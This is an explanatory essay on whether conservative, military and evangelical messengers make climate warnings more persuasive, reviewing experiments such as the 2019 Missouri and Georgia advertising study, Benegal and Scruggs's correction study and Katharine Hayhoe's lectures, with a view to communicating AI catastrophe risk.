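# Conservative, Evangelical and Military Messengers on Climate Change, and What They Suggest for AI Risk

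## Why it may matter who delivers a warning

Researchers who study persuasion treat the content of a warning separately from its speaker, and they call the information a listener has about the speaker the *source cue*. If a climatologist, a Republican senator, a Baptist pastor and a retired admiral all read out the same paragraph about rising temperatures, an audience may believe one of them more readily than another.

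Hoping to reach conservatives who distrust the usual advocates, American climate campaigners have looked for *in-group messengers*, speakers who belong to a group the audience identifies with, such as its party or its church. The same approach might spread concern about *AI catastrophe risk*, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, across American party lines. Experiments on climate change are the natural place to look for evidence on whether it would.

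### A divided audience

In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, including people who only lean toward each party, told pollsters that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The gap was 54 points, and it has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026).

More education does not narrow the partisan gap. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for climate change, against 63% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every education level. This pattern is evidence against what psychologists call the information deficit model, the idea that people would come to agree if someone explained the science to them. Van Boven and Sherman (2021), in *Elite influence on public attitudes about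 climate policy*, consider that model incomplete at best and argue that forces other than ideology, including party leaders, largely manufactured the division.

Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they trust scientists. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists act for the good of the public. Climate scientists divide opinion more than scientists in general. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated several kinds of scientist from 1 to 5 on qualities such as competence, prudence and freedom from bias. Liberals' ratings exceeded conservatives' by 0.85 points for scientists in general (2025), 1.32 for climate scientists (2023) and 0.28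 for AI scientists (2025). The divide over climate scientists also appears outside the United States. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* describes a 26-country study in which people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did in 22 countries. The reverse was true in China and Indonesia.

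Still, distrust of scientists can explain only part of Republicans' doubt about the cause of warming. About 65% of Republicans express confidence in scientists, while 21% accept what almost all climate scientists say about the cause. If the two surveys are comparable, at least four in ten Republicans trust scientists in general but don't accept their view on this subject. Persuading these people would take more than a messenger from a profession they trust, because they already trust scientists.

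### Four ways a speaker could persuade

The simplest explanation is that people trust those who resemble them. According to the social identity account in *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors* (Fielding and Hornsey, 2016), people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and they judge fellow members more likable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than outsiders. Even a weak connection can be enough. In one experiment the paper cites, a scientist explaining recycled water stressed that she lived in the same region as her listeners, and those who identified strongly with the region were more supportive of the idea. The account predicts that a messenger's group membership will not help, and may hurt, with listeners outside the group, because people tend to dismiss information from an opposing group whatever its merits.

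However, people decide whom to trust partly by what the speaker concludes. Fielding and Hornsey describe research in which people with egalitarian values were far more willing than people with hierarchical, individualistic values to recognise someone as an expert when that person called climate change a high risk. When the expert called it a low risk, the pattern reversed. A Republican who warns about climate change may therefore lose some standing as a Republican. Something similar may have happened in a 2026 study by Carpenter and Cruz. *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* presented a conservative radio host as an advocate of a meat tax, and Democrats felt closer to the host than Republicans did.

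A speaker can also persuade people by showing that their group accepts a belief. Someone who half suspects that the climate is warming may hold back because it seems to be the other side's view. A party leader's endorsement removes that worry. Such an endorsement is an *elite cue*, a signal from a prominent figure about where their side stands. Van Boven and Sherman argue that these cues work mainly because people infer from them what others in their group think. In experiments they review, participants learned which party's politicians backed a climate policy, then estimated how strongly ordinary Democrats and Republicans would support it. Those estimates predicted participants' own support. Once the analysis accounted for the estimates, the politicians' stance no longer had a significant effect of its own.

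Another explanation is that people follow leaders because leaders know more. Van Boven and Sherman reply that the people who know most about climate policy respond more strongly to party cues, which would be odd if followers were only making up for what they don't know. That is a fair point, but the evidence for the permission account is correlational, as they concede. Causation could run the other way, since someone who likes a policy may well guess that fellow party members like it too.

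Permission should have little effect on outsiders, since learning what Republicans think doesn't give a Democrat permission to believe anything. It could even push Democrats away from the position. People tend to assume that the two parties disagree, so one party's support for a position can look like a reason for the other to oppose it. Moving away from a position because the other party's leaders support it is called *out-party backlash*.

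Another possible explanation is that a warning persuades when it comes from a *surprising source*, a speaker who says the opposite of what people expect from the speaker's group. When an oil executive calls for a carbon tax, listeners may reason that only strong evidence could have led the executive to do so. That reasoning doesn't depend on sharing the executive's party, so outsiders should respond about as much as insiders. Direct evidence is scarce. In the nearest case in Fielding and Hornsey, people read an article promoting sustainability. Their intentions to act were weaker when its author was a typical environmentalist, the sort who organises protest rallies, than when the author was an atypical one. But the same research found that people stereotype environmentalists as militant and eccentric, so the result may reflect dislike of the activist rather than surprise.

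On climate change, the effect of surprise is also hard to separate from the effect of shared identity. A Republican who warns other Republicans is both a member of their party and an unexpected messenger, since people expect such warnings from Democrats.

The
 messenger may also matter because some speakers suit some frames better than others. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses, such as national security or the environment. An admiral has more authority on flooded naval bases than on coral reefs. If the fit comes from expertise, people outside the speaker's group should respond to it as well as those inside. If it comes from shared values, as when a pastor appeals to care for God's creation, it should work on listeners who hold those values, whether or not they belong to the pastor's church.

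Research on framing is only indirectly relevant here, because it studies how well arguments suit listeners and leaves out the speaker. Conservatives have responded better to messages about keeping nature pure than to messages about a moral duty not to damage it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Principle 6*. However, *Green and Good?* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults in which matching a message's moral language to the listener's moral outlook brought no benefit. A mismatch did make the message seem less effective, so a poor match may hurt a message more than a good match helps it.

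### Measuring the shared-identity advantage

A study of Republicans alone cannot choose between these explanations, because they differ most over what happens to everybody else. Hence the need for a measure that includes outsiders. The *shared-identity advantage* is the extra persuasion a speaker achieves among members of their own group, beyond what the same speaker achieves with everyone else. It is a difference of differences:

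shared-identity advantage = (gain over a comparison speaker among insiders) − (gain over the same comparison speaker among outsiders)

In a hypothetical experiment, a Republican speaker and a scientist deliver the same climate message, each to a random half of the Republicans and a random half of the Democrats.

| Listeners (invented figures) | Agree after hearing the Republican speaker | Agree after hearing the scientist | Gain |
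|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Democrats | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

The Republican speaker gains 6 points among Republicans and 4 among Democrats. The gain among Democrats can't come from a shared party, so it must come from something else, such as general credibility, surprise or a better speaking voice. Subtracting those 4 points from the 6 leaves 2 that are due to shared identity. A campaigner who tested the message only on Republicans would attribute all 6 to shared identity.

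Even the 2 points depend on using a scientist as the comparison. Republicans trust scientists less than Democrats do, so replacing the scientist with anyone else could help more among Republicans. Adding a third speaker with no known politics would show how much of the advantage comes from liking the Republican and how much from being less receptive to the scientist.

An advantage can be large partly because the message lost support in the other party. Suppose the Republican speaker in the example had put Democrats off, and agreement among them had fallen by 3 points. The advantage would then be 6 − (−3) = 9 points, although the gain among Republicans would still be 6 points. A campaign that wants broad support has to look at both gains as well as the difference between them.

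The advantage also depends on the scale used to measure it. Democrats in the example start at 80% and have little room to rise. The Republican speaker raises the odds of agreement (the number who agree for each one who does not) by about 31% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans, so the advantage changes sign when measured in odds. Percentage points are easier to follow and closer to what a campaigner cares about, but when the two parties start so far apart, a small advantage in points is weak evidence.

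The 2-point advantage is also very hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each of the four cells of the table, its 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points in either direction. Real effects are not obviously larger. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes a Stanford-led "tournament" of ten much-cited messaging strategies in which the most influential message moved beliefs by only a few points. Random error will often hide a difference between two gains of that size, so a small experiment that finds no advantage does not show that none exists.

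### What each kind of study can show

*Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, lists three studies in support of trusted messengers, including conservative politicians, the military and an evangelical scientist. How persuasive these studies should be depends on their designs, but reviews often count studies without assessing how much each could have shown.

Surveys of an audience before and after it hears a speaker provide the weakest evidence. *Counteracting climate denial* reports that belief in climate change rose among evangelical students after a lecture by an evangelical climate scientist. On its own, a rise like this doesn't show whether the students responded to the scientist's faith, to the evidence in the lecture, or to being asked the same questions twice, which may have hinted at the expected answers. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the message. In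 the second of Carpenter and Cruz's two experiments, average attitudes toward the meat tax shifted by 1.15 points between the two surveys, while attitudes toward animal testing, which the message did not target, shifted by 1.37. Carpenter and Cruz could discount such drift because they had randomly assigned people to different speakers, which a simple before-and-after survey does not do.

In a *bundled treatment*, the speaker and the wording of an experimental message change together, so even random assignment can't separate their effects. Suppose an admiral talks about security and a scientist talks about ecosystems. The experiment can show that the admiral's message is more persuasive, which may be all a campaign needs to know, but it can't show whether the speaker or the argument made the difference.

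Researchers sometimes vary the speaker and the wording together to make messages more realistic. In their first experiment, Carpenter and Cruz kept the text identical for every speaker and found no simple advantage for a speaker who shared the listener's politics. In the second, they adjusted the language because a radio host, a professor and a chief executive would not plausibly use the same words. An advantage then appeared, but only for the liberal professor. The comparison cannot show whether the wording made the difference, because the speakers and the outcome measure also changed between the experiments.

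A *factorial experiment* varies speaker and wording independently to measure the effect of each. The admiral and the scientist would each deliver the security argument to some listeners and the environmental argument to others, which makes four messages, or eight groups if the study includes both Democrats and Republicans. If the admiral is more persuasive than the scientist on both arguments, the speaker matters regardless of frame. An advantage only on security would point to the fit between speaker and argument. With both parties in the sample, researchers can also calculate the difference of differences from the same data. This is the best design for finding causes, but it does not by itself separate trust from permission. To do that, researchers would have to vary what listeners learn about their group's opinion separately from who is speaking.

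Field experiments rank highest because they test persuasion in ordinary life, where people can shut the door or soon forget what they heard. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports one in which research assistants read a script about climate change to 158 Americans on their doorsteps. Earlier tests of messages about scientific consensus had mostly taken place in laboratories. The Stanford-led team also plans to move from surveys to the field. One reason to do so is that, as Reinhart and Pobis report, none of its messages made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organisations, even where attitudes had shifted.

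However, a field experiment does not by itself separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. If every canvasser is a local pastor with a sermon about stewardship, a successful result supports sending out more pastors with that sermon, but it doesn't show whether a stranger with the same text would have done as well. The strongest test would be a factorial field experiment, which varies the messenger and the message independently, with several thousand listeners from each party.

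## Republican and conservative messengers

In the summer of 2019, a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and two prominent Republicans appeared in online advertisements about climate change in Missouri's 2nd congressional district, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. The advertisements were part of a field experiment that Goldberg, Gustafson, Rosenthal and Leiserowitz reported in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). According to Grist, earlier tests of conservative messengers had mostly taken place in controlled settings where people were paying close attention.

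### Conservative speakers in online advertisements

The researchers randomly assigned zip codes within the two districts to receive the videos or serve as a control group. According to The Journalist's Resource, they surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it, half of whom had received the videos. The second survey included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents. People in the treatment group received about seven videos each over the month.

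The campaign tried to reach only people it might persuade. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that an advertising company, Centro, aimed the videos at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. Goldberg told Grist that trying to sway people firmly on the left or right is either of little use or too difficult. His team chose politically mixed districts because people who live near others with different views are generally more open to changing their own.

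Each speaker made a different case. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, said that climate action could create jobs and wealth without bigger government. Katharine Hayhoe, the evangelical scientist, presented clean energy as a way to protect "our way of life". General Ron Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. The fourth speaker was Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank.

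After the campaign, Republicans in the treatment group were more likely than those in the control group to accept each claim below. The Journalist's Resource reports increases among Democrats on two of the claims.

| Share who agree that global warming… | Republicans: control | Republicans: videos | Gap | Democrats: control | Democrats: videos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is real | 33% | 40% | 7 | 87% | 93% | 6 |
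| is caused by humans | 19% | 29% | 10 | 76% | 85% | 9 |
| will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | 16 | – | – | – |

*How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021) also reports gains among Republicans of 11 points in the issue's importance, 13 in worry and 12 in expected personal harm. Etter-Krause was writing for the company that ran the advertisements, which had an interest in a good result, but her other three figures match those in the table.

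These are large effects for advertising, though the sample was not big. If Republicans split evenly between treatment and control, each group had about 270, and the 7-point gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points. The 10-point and 16-point gaps look more reliable. The margins are somewhat wider in practice because the study assigned whole zip codes rather than individuals, and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

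On the first two questions, the gain among Republicans was one point larger than the gain among Democrats, which suggests that the videos' effect on these beliefs may have had little to do with belonging to the speaker's party. But that difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and it doesn't directly measure the advantage of shared identity, because the comparison is with no video instead of with another speaker. The pattern may be different for harm to future generations, where Republicans moved by 16 points and there is no reported rise among Democrats.

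It is also odd that Democrats' views shifted at all in a campaign aimed at conservatives. Centro's models may have selected atypical Democrats with conservative habits. Or the treatment zip codes may have happened to contain more concerned people to begin with, a problem the pre-campaign survey was meant to help rule out.

The experiment can't show how much the speakers mattered, because it tested speakers and messages together. It didn't test Keys's script with an unknown narrator, or Inglis's promise of jobs and wealth with a liberal senator. According to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, the videos combined social identity theory, elite cues and theories of persuasion. The campaign also tested its messages beforehand and used the results to choose which advertisements to show. In a commentary that Scimex quotes, Phillip Ehret concluded that messages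 can change Republicans' beliefs "as long as the right strategy is used in the right way". That is a reasonable reading of the result, but it doesn't identify which part of the strategy worked.

Survey experiments can vary the message and the messenger separately. In *Whose policy is it anyway?*, Diamond and Zhao (2021) did this for clean energy policy, showing 2,145 people messages that stressed either climate change or jobs and were attributed to different messengers. Some messages and some messengers worked across party lines. The simplest way to isolate the messenger's effect, though, is to keep the text fixed and change only the name attached to it.

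### The same correction from three kinds of speaker

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) used this method with 1,338 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read an article in which James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, dismissed climate regulation as alarmist and the science as unsettled. One group read nothing else. For the other three, the article continued with a correction that cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and ended with a quotation: over 90% of scientists agree, so it is time to defer to the experts.

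One version attributed the quotation to James Hansen, a former NASA climatologist, another to the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse, and the third to the Republican congressman Chris Smith. (An earlier pilot study attributed the same words to Chris Christie, then the Republican governor of New Jersey.) Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that scientists have reached a consensus on warming and that human activity is the main cause, and how important a problem climate change is.

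Republicans and independents responded best to the Republican's correction. The researchers' summary in The Monkey Cage, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), reports that his correction was up to 15% more effective than the scientist's on the seriousness of the problem. Democrats, too, agreed more with the science after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. A Democrat's correction did only slightly better than no correction.

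The results warrant caution because only a fifth of the participants called themselves Republicans, about 67 for each version of the article, though the analysis also counted independents who leaned toward the party. The groups were also unbalanced by chance, with Democrats making up 47% of those who read the Republican correction and 36% of those who read the Democratic one. Comparisons within each party are safer than a simple average over all participants, which would make the Republican look more persuasive than he was because Democrats accept climate science more readily.

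The quotation also doesn't mean quite the same thing from every speaker. A climatologist who tells people to defer to the experts is asking them to defer to him, whereas a congressman using the same words is deferring to others, which sounds more disinterested. The Republican's lead over the scientist might have been smaller with a quotation that lacked this line. The comparison between the two politicians does not have this problem.

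### Surprise, cost or shared party

Democrats' preference for the Republican over the Democrat is the main reason to think that people were not simply trusting members of their own party. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who endorses climate science is more believable because Republicans rarely do so and it may lose them votes. People learn little when a Democratic senator contradicts a Republican about the climate, since he would be expected to do so whatever the evidence. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, the researchers describe Republican support for climate science as "surprising" to all citizens, whatever their party.

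Research on American health-care reform supports the same conclusion. According to The Monkey Cage, Adam Berinsky found that Republicans were especially effective at countering the rumour that the reform would create "death panels". Republicans opposed the reform, so a Republican who defended it against a false charge was speaking against the party's interest.

Surprise and political risk are different, however, because a politician can surprise an audience without risking anything, or take a risk the audience doesn't know about. Benegal and Scruggs's published questions cover what participants believed about the climate, but not whether the speaker seemed surprising or brave. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

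The case for surprise as the explanation would be weaker if the Republican messenger had been much more persuasive among Republicans than among Democrats, because shared identity or permission to hold the belief could explain the difference. The study's abstract reports that the effects varied with the participant's party, and the pilot study, which 969 people completed, gives some idea of how.

| Average belief, from 1 to 10 | No correction | Scientists | Democrats | Republicans |
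|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: climate change exists | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Democrats: climate change exists | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Republicans: human activity affects it | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Democrats: human activity affects it | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Among Republicans, the Republican speakers did better than the scientists on both the existence of climate change and its cause. Among Democrats, they did as well as the scientists on existence and worse on cause. The shared-identity advantage is therefore about 0.4 points on existence and about 1 point on cause. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly a point, so neither is clearly different from zero.

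The pilot also used real quotations, so the wording changed with the speaker. Benegal and Scruggs ran the larger study to address this weakness. The Republican version said that a growing number of Republican senators were coming to accept climate change, which implied to Republican readers that they could accept it too, whoever the speaker was. The Democrats in the pilot also had little room to move on a 10-point scale. The pilot therefore doesn't prove that shared identity caused the effect, but it does show that surprise need not be the full explanation.

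Another rival explanation is that the effect of a correction may depend on the party of the person being corrected. Inhofe was a Republican, so a Republican who corrected him was contradicting a member of their own party, while a Democrat who did so was taking part in an ordinary partisan dispute. Researchers could test this by attributing the false claim to a Democrat or to nobody in particular.

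The explanations also differ on what should happen as more Republicans speak out. Surprise should fade, because the tenth Republican to endorse climate science is less remarkable than the first, so a campaign that relies on surprise could become less effective as more Republicans join it. The sense of permission should grow, because ten endorsements are better evidence of where the party stands than one. Trust in fellow members should stay about the same.

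### Where a shared party did seem to help

One experiment found clearer signs that shared identity had an effect, though only on some kinds of judgement. In *Optimizing climate change communication*, Republicans and Democrats read the same text, which set out the evidence for climate change and proposed a policy. The researchers credited it at random to a Republican or a Democratic author. Before and after reading, participants reported how favourably they viewed the position (their attitudes) and how plausible they found the scientific claims.

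Attitudes moved more when the author belonged to the reader's own party. This is exactly what a positive shared-identity advantage looks like.

The result was the reverse for plausibility, where an author from the other party had more influence. The theory behind the study predicts this, because it holds that people consult those like themselves on matters of preference but value someone who doesn't share their biases on matters of fact.

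The paper also reports that in-group authors changed attitudes most when they held a minority view within their party. Surprise could explain this, but the design can't establish that it does, because the only in-group author with a minority view was a Republican read by Republicans, and the only one with a majority view was a Democrat read by Democrats. The comparison is therefore between Republican and Democratic readers, who differ in many other ways, including how strongly they already felt about the climate.

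The plausibility result is hard to reconcile with Benegal and Scruggs. Their questions about scientific consensus and human causes are factual, but Republicans responded better to a correction from a Republican than to one from a Democrat. Participants had just read a Republican's denial, which may have turned the correction into a dispute about what Republicans think. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment in which only some participants read the denial first.

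### When Republicans moved the other way

Zhou (2016) reports a less encouraging result in *Full of Hot Air?*, a doctoral dissertation whose experiment also appeared as an article, *Boomerangs versus Javelins*. In early 2014, Zhou recruited 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Most of them read a short passage in which a fictional former congressman, either a Republican or a Democrat, called for government action on climate change. The passage stressed one of four themes: economics, national security, moral justice or natural disasters. About 53 people read each of the eight versions, and a ninth group read only a neutral statement about the issue.

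Zhou took the fictional congressman's economic quotation from Inglis, the security one from an American admiral, the moral one from Ban Ki-moon, who was then head of the United Nations, and the one about disasters from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

Participants then answered three questions about regulation, taxes and government action, which together gave a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 18 (strongly supportive). The control group averaged 8.6. All eight passages produced lower scores, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. Reading a passage lowered support by an average of 1.3 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073).

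Support fell by 3.2 points among people with a strong interest in politics, who made up 37% of the sample, and barely changed among the rest. In a commentary for the website RealClimate, Zhou (2016) explains that people who follow politics are better at recognising which positions go with which party, so they can tell more quickly that a message conflicts with their side and have more arguments ready against it.

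The speaker's party made no systematic difference. Averaged over the four arguments, support fell by 1.2 points after the Republican spoke and by 1.5 after the Democrat. This gap of about 0.3 points favours the Republican, but its margin of error is roughly 1 point, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from a Republican speaker but not a modest one. In the economic version, where both men used Inglis's words, the Republican did slightly worse than the Democrat, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

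Because Zhou studied only Republicans, the experiment can't measure the shared-identity advantage. Its result still counts against both shared identity and surprise as explanations. A Republican who asks Republicans to support climate action is both a fellow member and a surprising source, yet he didn't outperform a Democrat. The result counts a little less against the idea that speakers persuade more when they risk something by speaking, since a former congressman has no seat to lose.

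Much of the apparent conflict with the other studies comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Goldberg's team and Benegal and Scruggs mostly asked whether climate change is real, human-caused or serious. Zhou asked about taxes and regulation, which many Republicans dislike for reasons unrelated to the climate. Someone could accept the science from a Republican and still reject his argument for a carbon tax. This doesn't explain all of the conflict, because politically interested Republicans in Zhou's experiment also became less willing to take personal steps such as changing what they bought.

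The audiences also differed. Centro tried to avoid the people most hostile to the message, while Zhou's sample included committed partisans whom the advertisements would rarely have targeted. The two results are compatible if conservative messengers persuade the middle of the party but irritate its most engaged members. Those members are more likely to vote in primaries and talk about politics, so annoying them could hurt a campaign more than its average effect suggests.

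Studies conflict on whether a Republican persuades Republicans better than a Democrat does. Benegal and Scruggs found a clear difference, but Zhou did not. Baldwin and Lammers (2016) and Kim and colleagues (2021) also found no support for the idea that conservatives respond better to conservative messengers. These experiments justify expecting a small benefit from a Republican speaker in some settings, but not relying on one to win over Republicans.

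### Bob Inglis and the cost of dissent

Inglis appears often in this research because his career is the best-known example of what a Republican can lose by speaking about the climate. When he first entered Congress, he knew nothing about the issue except that Al Gore wanted action on it, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me", he told The Christian Science Monitor for *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* (2021). He later changed his mind and called for action, then lost his seat in a Republican primary in 2010. He went on to found republicEn, a group that makes a conservative case for climate policy.

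The Monkey Cage cites Inglis's defeat as an example of how such speech can hurt a politician's career. A primary loss can have many causes, and the timing alone does not show that his position on climate was the decisive one. But his persuasiveness depends on what listeners believe caused the loss, and those who think he gave up his career for his opinion have good reason to consider him sincere.

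Republicans may also take the same story as a sign that he is no longer one of them, because the voters who choose the party's nominees rejected him. Even if the defeat persuades outsiders that he is sincere, loyal Republicans may see it as proof of disloyalty, which would weaken the shared identity that was supposed to make him persuasive. His allies seem to be aware of the problem. Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate*, which hosts the videos from the 2019 experiment, introduces him as a former Republican congressman with a 100% rating from the National Rifle Association. The rating is unrelated to climate, but conservatives can see from it that he is still on their side about guns.

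A Republican who breaks with the party on climate change may become less persuasive to other Republicans, even while remaining a member. Carpenter and Cruz found that a speaker who shares the audience's politics persuades largely through "oneness", the listener's sense of overlapping with the speaker, and a speaker might lose that by dissenting. Zhou's results suggest otherwise, because Republicans punished the dissenting Republican no more than they punished the Democrat. But the dissenter was a fictional congressman with no record of defying his party, so readers had little reason to see him as a defector.

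A direct test would present the same speaker with different biographies. Some listeners would learn that he lost a primary over his views on climate change, some that he won re-election despite them, and some neither. Researchers would then ask listeners how sincere he seemed, whether they considered him a real Republican, and what they believed about climate change. If the lost primary raised his credibility among Democrats but lowered his standing among Republicans, campaigns would do better to look for dissenters who had won re-election.

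Such people are hard to recruit. In 2018, when Scott Pruitt ran the Environmental Protection Agency and cast doubt on climate science, several Republicans in Congress criticised his spending, but few challenged him on the science, according to The Monkey Cage. Sitting members of Congress still have the standing in their party that Inglis lost, and they could lose it the same way.

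## Evangelical and Catholic messengers

White evangelical Protestants doubt climate change more than any other major religious group in the United States, according to Veldman, Wald and colleagues, and they have a lot of influence in the Republican coalition. A scientist or pastor who shares their faith may be able to reach them and, unlike a politician, doesn't need to win a primary to keep speaking.

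The best-known example is Katharine Hayhoe, the evangelical climate scientist from the 2019 advertisements. Her father, Doug Hayhoe of Tyndale University College in Toronto, co-wrote two studies of how students at Christian colleges responded to her lecture.

### Katharine Hayhoe's lectures

The first study, *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017), took place at Houghton College, an evangelical college in New York State. The researchers divided 88 undergraduates into three groups. One attended a live lecture, another watched a recording, and the third watched a similar recording without the material on common misconceptions about climate change. All the students answered the same questions before and after.

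According to Skeptical Science (2017), a website that answers climate sceptics' arguments, about half of the students were conservatives and Republicans, and 63% identified as evangelicals. The lectures lasted 33 to 53 minutes, including about six minutes on ethics based on theology. Students moved toward accepting the science, or toward greater concern, on every question.

| Question | Students whose answer moved toward acceptance or concern |
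|---|---|
| Is global warming happening? | 48% |
| Are humans causing it? | 39% |
| Do scientists agree about it? | 27% |
| How worried are you? | 52% |
| How much harm will it do? | 67% |
| How high a priority should it be? | 55% |

Most of the other students gave the same answers as before. The three versions of the lecture did not differ significantly in their effects, but with about 30 students in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

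The second study, Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb's *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019), added students from Tyndale and Dallas Baptist University. It reuses data that Webb gathered at Houghton for his master's degree (Wellsville Regional News, 2019), so it is not an independent replication of the first.

The students watched a recording of a lecture that Katharine Hayhoe gave at Houghton in February 2015. At Dallas Baptist, the most politically conservative of the three institutions, the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). Concern about global warming rose from below 50% to over 70%. When the Dallas students took the survey again a month later, their answers to most questions still differed significantly from their original ones.

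The 36-point rise is about five times the gap on the same belief among Republicans in the 2019 advertising experiment. The setting probably explains some of the difference. The students watched a full lecture at their own college and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas the advertisements competed with everything else online.

Some students saw a longer lecture with a Christian framework, and others saw a shorter one that covered only the facts about climate change. The gains were at least as large with the shorter lecture, except on one question about Christian responsibility. This suggests that evangelical students don't need a religious argument to change their minds about climate change.

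Neither study can show whether they need a religious speaker. Every student saw Katharine Hayhoe, so no group heard the same lecture from someone who was not an evangelical. Students who saw the shorter version may also have already known about her faith.

Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb suggest that the setting, an evangelical college with a sponsor on its faculty, may matter more than the framing. Doug Hayhoe told Physics World that an equally gifted speaker "not identified as an evangelical" might do just as well if a church or Christian university hosted the talk. He may be right, but the study didn't vary the host either, since nobody watched the lecture at a secular university. An easy way to isolate the effect of the speaker's faith would be to show everyone the shorter lecture and tell only half of them that the lecturer is an evangelical.

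E. Calvin Beisner thinks the result needs no special explanation. He founded the Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that opposes costly policies against global warming. In The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*, he argues that students who hear only one side of a debate will naturally move toward it. Beisner has a stake in this, since the 2019 paper names his group as an opponent. Still, his argument is reasonable, and if he is right, a secular lecturer might have had the same effect.

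Beisner also complains that the 2019 paper never mentions that its lead author is the lecturer's father. The relationship is a good reason for researchers with no personal interest in her success to replicate the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. These researchers could also add a group that hears no lecture, since neither study's published account describes one.

Even a perfect replication at the same colleges would be weak evidence about evangelicals at large. More than a third of the Houghton students didn't identify as evangelicals, and Tyndale is in Canada. Age also matters. Lowe, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) write in *The generational divide over climate change among American evangelicals* that younger people could help to mobilise religious and political conservatives, who have generally been more opposed to climate action. Retired evangelicals might be harder to persuade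 than students, and would find it easier to leave a talk partway through.

### An evangelical leader's "conversion"

Paul Djupe and Gregory Gwiasda's earlier experiment, *Evangelizing the environment* (2010), did include people who received no message. It tested a real appeal by Reverend Rich Cizik, who urged the government to encourage fuel efficiency and reduce pollution to address global warming.

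One version of the text gave Cizik's position as a vice president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which it described as a group of 53 denominations with about 30 million members. Another left out his position but said that, after praying with others and reading Scripture, he had gone through a "conversion" on climate change. He likened it to an altar call, when people at an evangelical service come forward to commit themselves to Christ. A third version included both his position and his conversion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly they agreed that the government needs to do more about global warming.

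The conversion story suggests how a leader could avoid the problem Bob Inglis faced. A leader who breaks with his group might keep his standing if he reached his new view through prayer and the Bible, as members think a believer should.

*The effects of religious messages and endorsements on political attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) reanalysed the data, which cover 944 people, including 280 evangelicals. The table gives the paper's estimates in points on a 0–100 scale, with 95% margins of error.

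| Change in support for government action | Evangelicals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cizik's position in the association | −1.8 (± 6.9) | +2.1 (± 3.5) |
| Cizik's prayer and "conversion" | −2.0 (± 6.9) | −2.6 (± 3.5) |

Neither piece of information had a detectable effect on evangelicals. The effect of Cizik's position was 3.9 points lower among them than among everyone else, the opposite of a shared-identity advantage, but that difference has a margin of error of almost 8 points. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a small advantage, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least for a short text about a leader whom many participants may never have heard of.

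Other experiments with religious leaders had similar results. Sarkar and Coppock combined eight estimates of the effect of a religious leader's endorsement on subjects including climate, refugees and face masks. On average, an endorsement moved opinion by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.5. In the five experiments that included people from outside the leader's religious group, members of the group moved only 0.6 points more than outsiders, with a margin of error of about 4.5.

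Effects varied around these averages, and some endorsements worked. When evangelicals read that Franklin Graham, a well-known evangelical leader, had spoken in favour of masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, their rating of the importance of masks rose by 3.2 points. The gain was 5.3 points among those who did not go to church regularly and 2.0 among those who did. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a religious leader has most influence over the most devout.

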